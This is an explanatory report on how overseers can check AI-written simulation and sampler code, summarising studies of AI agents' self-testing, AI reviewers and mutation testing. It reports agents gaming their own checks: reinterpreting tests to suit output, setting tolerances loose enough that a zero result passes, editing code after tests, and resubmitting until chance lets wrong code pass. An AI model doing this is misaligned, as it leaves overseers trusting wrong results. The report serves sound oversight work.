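Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, studied finite element code, which calculates how structures bend and vibrate. The code is deterministic. Six AI models worked as agents on 17 tasks and could run and revise their programs before submitting them. Out of 1,020 attempts, 249 ended with a program that failed an independent evaluation, and AI judges classified the faults in each agent's own checks. One attempt can have several faults. The examples in the last column are invented, to show the same fault in a test of random code:

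| Fault in the agent's checks | Share of the 249 | The same fault with random code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left out relevant cases | 73.1% | Testing a binomial sampler only at p = 0.5, where confusing p with 1 − p changes nothing |
| Relied on general properties | 70.3% | Checking only that the probabilities add up to 1 |
| Shared an error with the program | 28.5% | Reading the rate of an exponential distribution as its mean in both the sampler and the expected result |
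| Changed the test or its interpretation to suit the output | 12.0% | Dismissing a low p-value as bad luck and trying another seed |
| Changed the program after the last test | 6.0% | Replacing a slow step with a faster one once the tests have passed |
| Set limits too loose to find real errors | 4.4% | Accepting any complication rate within 5 percentage points of 2% |

In one case, GPT-5.6 Luna set an error limit larger than the displacement it was calculating, so a program that returned zero would have passed. The program it submitted failed all six independent checks.

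The medical example in the table works the same way. Suppose a simulator should give 2% of patients a complication, and an agent tests it by simulating 1,000 patients and accepting any complication rate up to 7%. A program in which nobody ever has a complication would pass every time. A correct program produces about 20 complications, with a standard deviation of 4.4. A test that accepts only counts from 9 to 31 would fail a correct program about 1% of the time and would always catch the broken one.

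Loose limits may be more common in tests of random code, where a limit has to allow for chance as well as rounding. An agent may also widen the limit to stop false alarms, as human developers do.

The percentages cover only failed attempts. Nobody classified the checks behind successful attempts, so it is unclear how much each fault raises the risk of wrong code. The labels are also uncertain, because the three AI judges agreed completely on only 104 of the 249 cases and a fourth model decided the rest.

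### A separate tester

The model that wrote correct programs most often was not the best at writing tests. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a correct program in 87.1% of single attempts, the highest rate among 15 models, but on average only 49.9% of its tests accepted the correct program and rejected every faulty one. On the same measures, GPT-6 Astra scored 82.4% for programs and 82.6% for tests.

Hamdi and colleagues then had one of these two models write the program and the other write tests from the task description. The tester could run the compiled program but not read its source, and only the tester could approve a submission. With Astra as coder and Fable as tester, 79 of 85 submissions were correct, compared with 70 when Astra worked alone with one attempt. With the roles reversed, 75 were correct, only one more than when Fable worked alone. Neither model could run its code when working alone,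 so some of the improvement may come from the extra computation.

One of Astra's tests uses a technique that also suits random code. Fable's program matched a known solution almost exactly, but when Astra moved the object's whole boundary by the same amount, a point inside did not move with it because a derivative was wrong. Similarly, adding 5 to the mean of a normal sampler should usually add 5 to every draw under the same seed, apart from rounding. This check has no false alarms from chance, but it cannot detect a wrong variance.

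### AI review of planted defects

*A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (Zhou, 2026) measures how well AI reviewers find errors in mostly deterministic tools that analyse X-ray observations. Zhou planted 65 defects, including reversed signs, degrees in place of radians, and tests that could not fail. Automatic checks stopped 18 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol then reviewed the other 47 and rejected 46 (98%), but it also rejected 40 of 69 changes that had no planted defect, a false-alarm rate of 58%.

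Many of the false alarms were still useful, because the reviewer mostly objected to incomplete tests and most of its objections identified real weaknesses. The eight models tested as reviewers each caught 31 to 46 of the 47 defects and rejected 0 to 40 of the 69 correct changes. The three models that caught the most defects also raised the most false alarms.

An AI review can also be random. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted one faulty program in the main experiment but rejected the identical code in two later runs. An overseer can estimate a reviewer's reliability by submitting the same faulty program several times.

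One of the automatic checks requires a test that runs the tool twice and compares the outputs within a tolerance. A correct sampler could fail this test if its seed varies between runs, and an agent could make it pass by fixing the seed, which would leave the distribution untested.

The pipeline used random code to search for a time lag between two signals, shuffling one signal 1,000 times to see how strong a correlation chance alone could produce. Zhou notes that this can make a correlation look more significant than it is, because shuffling destroys any resemblance between neighbouring values. To detect this, a tester could generate many pairs of unrelated signals whose neighbouring values resemble each other, and count how often the method reports a p-value below 0.01. If the rate is much higher than 1%, the method is wrong for such data. Checking that two runs agree would not reveal the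 problem.

Reading code can expose an error in a branch that no test runs, but it does not measure how far the output distribution is from its target. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, AI models repaired fewer errors after another model's review than after seeing statistical results. Zhou's benchmark does not show whether a reviewer would notice code that used 0.51 instead of 0.5.

### Judging whether an error matters

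Some errors in a simulator don't change its conclusion. *SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models can tell when this is the case, using a simulator of the servers that run language models. Its runs were repeatable, so chance played no part. The researchers planted seven errors, one at a time. One error made the code interpolate between two values with y₀ + r y₁ instead of y₀ + r(y₁ − y₀).

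The problems came in pairs with the same planted error but different workloads. For both workloads, the faulty simulator recommended the same server design out of four. The correct simulator recommended that design for one workload and a different design for the other. A model that always followed the faulty simulator's recommendation would therefore score 50%.

GPT-6 Astra chose the right design 95% of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol 86%, while the other 11 models scored between 49% and 67%. Noticing the error was not enough, since about a quarter of the responses that identified it still chose a wrong design. For three models, Hwang and colleagues added an instruction to read the simulator's source and check it against the description of the system:

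| Model | Told to read the source | Identified the error (of 174) | Right when the recommendation was sound (of 87) | Right when it was unsound (of 87) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | No | 171 | 69 | 81 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Yes | 171 | 67 | 82 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 112 | 76 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | 166 | 60 | 59 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | No | 82 | 86 | 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Yes | 123 | 78 | 21 |

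After the instruction, GPT-5.6 Sol rejected more bad recommendations but also more good ones, so its overall score rose only from 63% to 68%. Luna's score fell from 59% to 57%. This resembles loosening the rejection threshold in a statistical test, which raises both the power and the false-alarm rate. The instruction also implies that something may be wrong, so part of the change could come from suspicion rather than from reading the code.

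With a random simulator, the models would also have to judge whether chance could explain the difference between two designs. If average waits are 10.0 and 10.3 minutes, each with a standard error of 0.2, the ranking is uncertain even when the code is correct.

### An automated judge for simulations

*A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (Yang, 2026) describes a system that checks AI-written solvers, most of them deterministic. Before the code runs, the judge checks whether the problem has a stable solution and whether the numerical method should converge to it. After the code runs, the judge checks properties such as conservation of mass.

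Yang counted silent failures, which are wrong answers given without a warning. Without the judge, 56 of 134 cases (42%) failed silently. The checks made before running the code reduced this to eight, and the later checks reduced it to two (1.5%). The 134 cases were 12 problems that Yang used to design the checks, 50 inputs written to make the system fail, and 72 tasks from 12 outside scientists. Because of this mixture, neither percentage estimates the error rate in ordinary use.

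The best evidence comes from the 72 outside tasks, where the success rate was 53% without the judge and 89% with it. With the judge, only one task ended in a wrong answer. The judge rejected five tasks, three of them correctly because they had no stable solution, and two others ran out of memory. Yang, the sole author, works for the company developing the system and discloses this as a significant conflict of interest. An independent coordinator managed the tasks. Yang did not compare the judge with a human analyst doing the same checks.

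The error bounds depend on a specification that an AI model writes. The specification contained wrong equations for four of 20 inputs chosen to provoke mistakes. Yang states in one place that the judge caught all four, and in another that it caught 75%.

Checks like these would miss many errors in random code. In an epidemic simulator, for instance, the numbers of healthy, infected and recovered people add up to the whole population in every run, even if the infection probability is twice what it should be.

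### Planting errors to measure power

None of these studies shows how small an error an AI-written test of a sampler can detect, but an overseer can measure this by planting errors. Software engineers call the method *mutation testing*. A *mutant* is a copy of the program with one deliberate change, and a test "kills" the mutant if it fails. With random code, a test kills a given mutant only some of the time, and that probability is the test's power against the error. The overseer can estimate it as follows:

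1. Plant an error of known size. For example, multiplying every draw of a normal sampler by √1.02 raises its variance by 2%.
2. Run the whole test on the mutant several hundred times with new random numbers. The share of failures estimates the power.
3. Do the same with the unchanged program to estimate the false-alarm rate.
4. Repeat with smaller and larger errors.

A test of the variance that uses 10,000 draws, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, would give these results on average:

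| Planted increase in the variance | Share of tests that fail |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1% |
| 1% | 3% |
| 2% | 13% |
| 5% | 82% |
| 10% | Nearly 100% |

The test reliably detects errors of 10% but misses a 2% error 87% of the time. A formula could have predicted this, but planting errors also works for tests with no such formula, including ones an agent invented. With 200 repetitions, the estimated power is usually within about seven percentage points of the true value. The repetitions take little time for a fast sampler, but for simulation-based calibration with 500 one-minute fits each, they would take 69 days on one machine, so the overseer would need a smaller model or fewer repetitions.

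*Automated Assertion Generation and Regression Testing for Machine Learning Notebooks* (2025) applies the second step to data-analysis code, running each mutant 30 times and recording the share of runs in which a test fails. The third step matters because unmutated programs can also look like mutants. In *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), an existing method classed retrained but unmutated neural networks as mutants in 6% of cases. Tests that fail at random also inflate the number of mutants killed (*FlakiMe*, 2019). If a suite has 20 independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, at least one fails 64% of the time on a correct program, so the suite could seem to kill most mutants without detecting any.

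Standard mutation tools are poorly suited to random code. Jarma, Dall and colleagues (2026), in *Software Testing Meets Bayesian Workflow*, used one to make 3,797 mutants of probabilistic programs. Most of the mutants crashed before a test could assess their results. The most effective type of change replaced one number with another, but it caused only 133 test failures. Jarma and colleagues recommend mutations that alter parameter values. In `random.random() < 0.3`, for example, changing 0.3 to 0.31 shows whether a test can find a subtle error much better than changing `<` to `>`, which raises the probability from 30% to 70%, a difference almost any test would catch.

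Jarma and colleagues also ran 123 tests of such programs 200 times each, and only six passed on some runs and failed on others. This is encouraging for automating statistical checks, but consistent results are not evidence that a test can detect errors, because a test whose limits are too loose also passes consistently.

Barnes considers planted errors especially important when the same agent writes the code, writes the tests and evaluates the tests. If that agent also chooses the errors, it may choose ones that its tests already catch. The overseer should therefore choose some of the errors and keep them secret from the agent. Good candidates include past mistakes such as a missing correction factor after a change of variable, or a variance passed to a function that expects a standard deviation.

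### Changes that leave the distribution alone

Some mutations don't change the output distribution. If U is uniform between 0 and 1, −ln U and −ln(1 − U) follow the same exponential distribution, although a fixed seed gives different draws. Replacing one with the other creates an *equivalent mutant*, which a statistical test should not reject. Counting equivalent mutants as misses understates how many real errors a test catches. If 40 of 100 mutants are equivalent and a test detects 45 of the other 60, it has caught 75% of the real errors, but counting all 100 mutants would give it a score of 45%.

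Algebra or a complete enumeration of a small case can prove that a mutant is equivalent to the original program. Jarma and colleagues instead compared draws from the original and mutated programs, and found no significant difference in distribution for any mutant that ran and passed its test. The tests had therefore not missed a large error, but comparing draws cannot rule out a very small one.

Equivalent mutants can also show whether a test of random code checks the output distribution. If an overseer replaces U with 1 − U, a test of the distribution should fail no more often than before. A test that compares the output with stored values from a fixed seed will fail, even though the distribution is still right.

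### Errors that the writer and the tester share

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that research by AI agents will contain systematic errors that reviewers miss, even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone. The paper is about research on making advanced AI safe, but two of its reasons also apply to samplers.

Training on human approval tends to remove the errors that reviewers notice and leave the others. Revising code until it passes its tests has a similar effect. Suppose an agent's first drafts contain 90 obvious errors and ten subtle ones, and testing removes 89 of the obvious errors but only two of the subtle ones. Eight of the nine remaining errors are subtle, and running the same tests again will probably not find them.

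AI systems share weights, training data and training methods, so their errors are correlated. If two testers each miss 10% of bugs independently, 1% of bugs get past both. If they miss the same 10%, the second tester catches no additional bugs.

Bowkis and colleagues describe writing code for an experiment as a "crisp" task, meaning it has clear criteria for success, though they accept that such tasks contain many judgement calls. A sampler has a clear criterion because its target distribution is fixed. But checking every aspect of that distribution can take an impossible number of draws, so someone has to judge which aspects to test.

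An AI agent's judgement of random code is easier to check than most conclusions of safety research. An overseer can measure the power and false-alarm rate of an AI-written test by running it on programs with secretly planted errors and on a correct program, without trusting the agent that wrote it. An error that neither the overseer nor the agent thought of could still get through.

Using a tester from another company may reduce the correlation, but these studies do not measure by how much. In Zhou's trials, GPT-5.6 Sol rejected code from another OpenAI model 2.8 times per tool on average, compared with 1.6 to 2.8 times for code from three other companies' models. It showed no sign of favouring its own company's model, but there were only five to ten trials for each model. Models from different companies are trained on many of the same publications, so they could repeat the same published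 mistake, such as the acceptance ratio that was wrong in 15 papers.

Hiding the source code, as Hamdi and colleagues did, stops a tester from copying the program's formulas into its expected results. But the tester also cannot see, for example, that a Poisson sampler switches to a different algorithm for large means. An overseer could have one agent write tests from the specification alone and another read the code for branches those tests never reach.

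A separately written data generator is more independent of the sampler if a person writes it. If two AI systems write the generator and the sampler from the same ambiguous description, they may misread it in the same way, as happened with the doubled demand in the factory experiment.

A human-written specification gives the tester a reference that the coding agent did not produce, but an agent can still misread it. Kimi K3 misinterpreted a material parameter in a task description written by researchers, then used the same interpretation in its tests. Adding a few worked-out consequences to the specification makes such misreadings less likely. For example, it could state that waiting times are exponential with a rate of 2 per hour, that the mean is therefore 30 minutes, and that 13.5% of waits last more than an hour. If an agent misread the 2 as a mean of two hours, 61% of waits would last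 more than an hour, and a few dozen draws would expose the mistake.

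## Power and cost when an overseer checks many programs

An overseer may receive hundreds of programs from AI agents, many of them revised and resubmitted. Even a small false-alarm rate then adds up, and each resubmission gives a wrong program another chance to pass by luck.

### False alarms

A correct program that has to pass ten independent checks, each with a false-alarm rate of 1%, passes them all with probability 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, so the checks reject about 96 of every 1,000 correct programs. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 per check, they reject about one in 10,000. By the earlier formula for a single average, the stricter rate needs 2.2 times as many draws for the same power.

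If the ten checks are ten test quantities from the same fits, they are not independent. Modrák and colleagues report that quantities with the same inputs tend to deviate from uniformity to a similar degree, so the actual number of false alarms probably lies between 10 and 96.

Each alarm takes someone's time to check. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) describes an AI reviewer that comments on every proposed change to OpenAI's internal code. By Trębacz's rule, a comment is worth making only if the harm it prevents outweighs the effort of checking it and the harm it does if it is mistaken. Checking can be slow. More than once, she thought a comment on her own code was wrong and found that it was right only after studying it closely for an hour. At an hour per alarm, 96 false alarms would take 96 hours to check. With the stricter checks, false alarms from the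 same 1,000 programs would take about six minutes in total, on average.

A strict threshold takes a lot of computing time when the tester has to simulate the p-value. With N simulations the p-value cannot fall below 1/(N + 1), so a threshold of 1 in 100,000 requires at least 99,999 simulations. *ldmppr* (2026), which presents software for modelling the positions and sizes of objects such as trees, reports that 2,500 simulations for a goodness-of-fit check took 53 seconds on one core. At that speed, 99,999 would take about 35 minutes. Most correct programs need far fewer, because after a few dozen the p-value is clearly too high to reject the program. Stopping early to reject is riskier. Stoepker and Castro describe a tester who is tempted to stop because none of the first 30 simulated values exceeds the observed one, but this shows only that the p-value is probably below 10%.

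### Retries

Suppose a test catches a wrong program 80% of the time, and the agent resubmits the program without fixing the error. In five attempts with new random numbers, the program passes at least once with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Five attempts is the default limit in Zou and colleagues' system. Edits to unrelated code have the same effect, even if the agent isn't trying to exploit chance.

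Real tests can miss errors more often. Gandy and Scott introduced a correlation of 0.5 into a prior that should have had none, and their sequential rank test rejected the sampler only 55% of the time. In five independent attempts, that sampler would have a 95% chance of passing at least once.

The next table compares remedies for a test that checks a single average and has 80% power and a 1% false-alarm rate at the first attempt. It assumes the error stays the same throughout.

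| Rule | Wrong program accepted | Correct program rejected | Draws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One attempt only | 20% | 1% | n |
| Accept any pass in five attempts | 67% | Almost never | n per attempt |
| The same, with a larger test | 20% | Almost never | 1.57n per attempt |
| The same, pooling all draws so far | 20% | Less than 0.1% | n per attempt |
| Any pass in five, then one unseen test | 13% | 1% | n per attempt, plus n |

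The larger test needs 95.6% power per attempt to reject a wrong program on all five attempts 80% of the time (0.956⁵ ≈ 0.8). A tester can also reach this power without extra draws by rejecting beyond 1.71 standard errors instead of 2.58. A correct program then fails a single attempt 9% of the time but almost never fails all five. Either method works only if the overseer enforces the limit of five attempts. An agent with 50 attempts would get the wrong program accepted 89% of the time.

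Pooling works because evidence from a failed attempt still counts at the next one. Almost all of the remaining 20% comes from programs that pass at the first attempt. But if the agent has repaired the program, the old draws count against correct code. The overseer can run the old and new versions with the same seeds and pool the draws if the outputs are identical. Different outputs do not prove that the agent fixed anything, since reordering the random calls also changes the outputs.

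The overseer keeps the inputs and test quantities of the unseen final test secret and runs it once. The 13% is 67% × 20%, which assumes that this test has 80% power against the remaining errors. Those errors tend to be ones that the known tests miss, so a final test that repeats the same quantities may have almost no power. If the agent receives a detailed report of a failure, the overseer needs a new final test for the next version. Trębacz notes a related risk at OpenAI, where the same model writes and reviews code, so it may write code that its own review does not catch.

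A sensible policy is to limit attempts, pool draws when the sampler has not changed, and always finish with an unseen test.

### How many accepted programs are wrong

If a fraction e of submitted programs are wrong, and the checks have power p and false-alarm rate a, the share of accepted programs that are wrong is

e(1 − p) / [e(1 − p) + (1 − e)(1 − a)].

Xu and colleagues found that 15% to 47% of the runnable programs were misspecified, depending on which AI model wrote them. The table uses those two misspecification rates and an assumed one of 2%, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The last column allows five attempts, so correct programs almost always pass.

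| Submitted programs that are wrong | 50% power | 80% power | 95% power | 80% power, five attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% (assumed) | 1.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| 15% | 8.2% | 3.4% | 0.9% | 10.6% |
| 47% | 30.9% | 15.2% | 4.3% | 37.3% |

The same test can therefore leave one wrong program in every 250 or one in every seven, depending on who wrote the code. An overseer can estimate e by examining a random sample of submissions much more thoroughly than the rest.

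When errors are rare, most alarms may be false. If 2% of programs are wrong and ten independent checks together catch 80% of them, a false-alarm rate of 1% per check means that 85% of rejections are false alarms. Lowering the rate to 1 in 100,000 per check, with enough extra draws to still catch 80% of the wrong programs, reduces that share to 0.6%.

Lowering the false-alarm rate without adding draws means missing more faulty programs. With the correct program available for comparison, Xu and colleagues' combined check caught 88% of faulty programs at a false-alarm rate of 2%, and 76% at a rate of 1%. Among 1,000 programs of which 150 are wrong, the stricter setting would avoid about eight false alarms but accept 18 more wrong programs. The stricter setting is worthwhile only if a false alarm does more than twice as much harm as a missed error.

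The power in these calculations is an average over all the errors that occur. If a test has 95% power against four in five errors but cannot detect the rest, its average power is 76%. More draws can raise that to at most 80%, and going higher requires a different kind of check.

### What the checks cost

The times below are for one processor core. The speeds are assumptions.

| Check | Assumed workload | Computing time |
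| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact identities | 1,000 random points at a millisecond each | 1 second |
| Goodness-of-fit test of a fast sampler | 1.4 million draws at a million per second | 1.4 seconds |
| SBC, fast model | 1,000 fits at one second | 17 minutes |
| SBC, slow model | 1,000 fits at ten minutes | 167 hours |
| Checking a finished proof | A few thousand lines | Minutes, plus several hours for a person to read the theorem and compare it with the code |

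Published running times cover an even wider range. For the samplers that Zou and colleagues generated, a run of 40,000 steps took between 0.01 seconds and 14 minutes, so the 1,000 runs for SBC would take between ten seconds and about ten days. Generating and checking a sampler usually took less than half an hour, so SBC can take far longer than writing the program.

*R2-GP* (2026), a study of priors for flexible regression models, needed 57,750 fits in Stan. The median fit took 1.3 minutes on four cores, but the mean was 5.9 minutes and the slowest fit took 4.7 hours. At the mean, 1,000 fits would use about 400 core-hours, while an estimate based on the median would be only 87. The full results also can't be ready until the slowest fit finishes, however many machines are available.

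*Bayesian Nonparametric Survival Regression with Time-Varying Covariates and Random Effects* (2026) reports a median of seven hours per fit in one of its simulation studies. SBC with 1,000 such fits would take about 7,000 core-hours, or three days on 100 cores. By contrast, *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* used small models that took seconds to a few minutes per fit. SBC still took up most of the computing time, but the whole study could run overnight on eight cores.

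Xu and colleagues call SBC impractical for large or compute-intensive models. That is true for routine checks of many programs, but SBC may be practical for one important program. If a core-hour costs $0.05 and an hour of an expert's time costs $100 (both assumptions), 7,000 core-hours cost $350, as much as 3.5 hours of the expert's time.

These prices also help in choosing a false-alarm rate. Among 1,000 correct programs, the stricter rate avoids 96 false alarms that would each take an hour to investigate, which saves $9,600. It requires about 1,180 extra fits per program if each program's ten checks share one set of 1,000 fits. Across the 1,000 programs, the extra fits cost about $16 at one second per fit and $9,800 at ten minutes per fit, so the stricter rate is clearly worth it for fast models and roughly breaks even for slow ones.

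### An order for the checks

Fast checks should come first, because they remove wrong programs before the slow checks start. Suppose 300 of 1,000 programs are wrong and checking exact identities catches half of them. These checks take 17 minutes in total and avoid 150 SBC runs, which would use 25,000 core-hours at 1,000 ten-minute fits per run. The slow checks are still necessary because they find different errors.

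A reasonable order for a posterior sampler is:

1. Compare the specification with what the program is for.
2. Run the program once on simulated data.
3. Check the formulas exactly. Zou and colleagues' system compares the slopes that the AI wrote with slopes from automatic differentiation at a set of test points, because doing so at every sampling step would be too slow. It also looks for unknowns that the density never uses, which the program would silently draw from their prior.
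4. Test each function that draws random values.
5. Run SBC in stages, with a separately written data generator.
6. Fit the real data, then check convergence and compare simulated data with the real data.
7. Run the unseen final test.

The guide *What is SBC?* suggests starting with one simulated dataset, to see whether the model crashes, and working up to 1,000 to find small errors. Talts and colleagues note that even a few simulations can reveal gross problems. For slow models, *Simulation-based calibration checking in model development workflow* recommends building and testing smaller submodels separately, which checks much of the code with little computation, and then testing the connections between them with a smaller number of full fits.

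Tests that use similar amounts of computing can differ in which errors they catch. In Gandy and Scott's experiment, the rank test caught the planted correlation 55% of the time, while the exact two-sample test caught it only 5% of the time with a similar amount of computing. A formal proof makes most sense for a component that many programs reuse, because the effort is then spread over all of them.

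### One sampler from specification to acceptance

In this invented example, a health service has tested a treatment in 12 clinics. It will adopt the treatment if the posterior probability that the average effect μ is above zero is at least 95%. An agent writes the sampler, and each fit takes two seconds. The overseer writes the data generator:

```python
def generate(s):
    mu = rng.normal(0, 5)
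    tau = abs(rng.normal(0, 5))
    theta = rng.normal(mu, tau, size=len(s))
    y = rng.normal(theta, s)
    return mu, tau, theta, y
```

Here `theta` holds the true effect in each clinic, `tau` is how much the effects vary, `s` holds the known standard errors, and `y` holds the observed effects.

**The smallest error that matters.** The overseer treats an error as serious if it moves a true probability of 95% by at least two percentage points. If the posterior is normal, zero lies 1.645 standard deviations below the mean at 95% and 1.476 below it at 93%. An error is therefore serious if it shifts the posterior mean toward zero by 0.17 standard deviations or makes the posterior standard deviation 11% too large.

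The overseer ranks five test quantities: μ, τ and, following Modrák and colleagues, the likelihood of all the data, the likelihood of the last clinic's data, and the prior density.

For each quantity, the tester adds a random fraction between 0 and 1 to the rank, divides by the number of possible ranks, and converts the result to the corresponding standard normal value. If the sampler is correct, these values have mean 0 and variance 1. Testing the mean and variance for five quantities takes ten tests, and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 per test keeps the overall rate at about 1 in 10,000. With 1,600 fits, the tests of μ detect the serious shift 99% of the time and the excess width 91% of the time. The run takes 53 minutes on one core.

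On the first attempt, the program runs and its formulas pass the exact checks. The overseer then looks at the first 100 fits, which take just over three minutes, and μ fails. The agent has read the prior's 5 as a variance instead of a standard deviation. The exact checks missed this because the agent made the same mistake in its joint density. In a simplified case with τ known to be 4 and all standard errors equal to 3, the converted ranks of μ would be about 1.5 times as spread out as they should be, and 100 fits would be enough to detect this 96% of the time.

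For the second attempt, the overseer adds to the specification that 5% of prior values of μ should lie beyond ±9.8, which would almost never happen with a variance of 5. The agent corrects the code, which then passes with 100 new datasets and then with 1,600. Checking at 100 datasets as well as at 1,600 at most doubles the false-alarm rate of each attempt. A few fits may fail to converge, as one to six in 1,000 did in Modrák and colleagues' tests of ordered proportions. The overseer reruns those fits for longer, because leaving them out would exclude the most difficult datasets.

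On the real data, four chains agree and give an effective sample size of 4,000. An estimated probability near 95% therefore has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, well below the 2 points that matter. Datasets simulated from the fitted model match the real data in both the spread between clinics and the largest effect.

The agent has not seen the final test, which takes another 1,600 fits. The test uses between three and 60 clinics, some with very small standard errors, and ranks the difference between the largest and smallest effects. Someone else also writes the model in Stan and compares the two posteriors on the real data. The sampler passes, and the overseer accepts it.

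All the SBC fits together take about two hours on one core, at two seconds per fit. At ten minutes per fit, they would take 567 core-hours, and the overseer might test submodels or accept being able to detect only larger errors.

Several kinds of error could still pass:

- A shift of 0.1 posterior standard deviations fails the test of μ only about a third of the time in 1,600 fits, and a variance that is 2% too large almost never fails. Neither matters for this decision, but they could for another use of the same code.
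- As in earlier examples, errors could remain in the far tails or in code for missing values, or could cancel across datasets.
- The model could fit well and still mislead. Xu and colleagues point out that predictive checks cannot distinguish two causal explanations that predict the same data. If the clinics gave the treatment mostly to healthier patients, μ could be above zero even though the treatment does nothing.
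- The agent could change the code after acceptance, so the overseer should accept one exact version and repeat the checks after any change.
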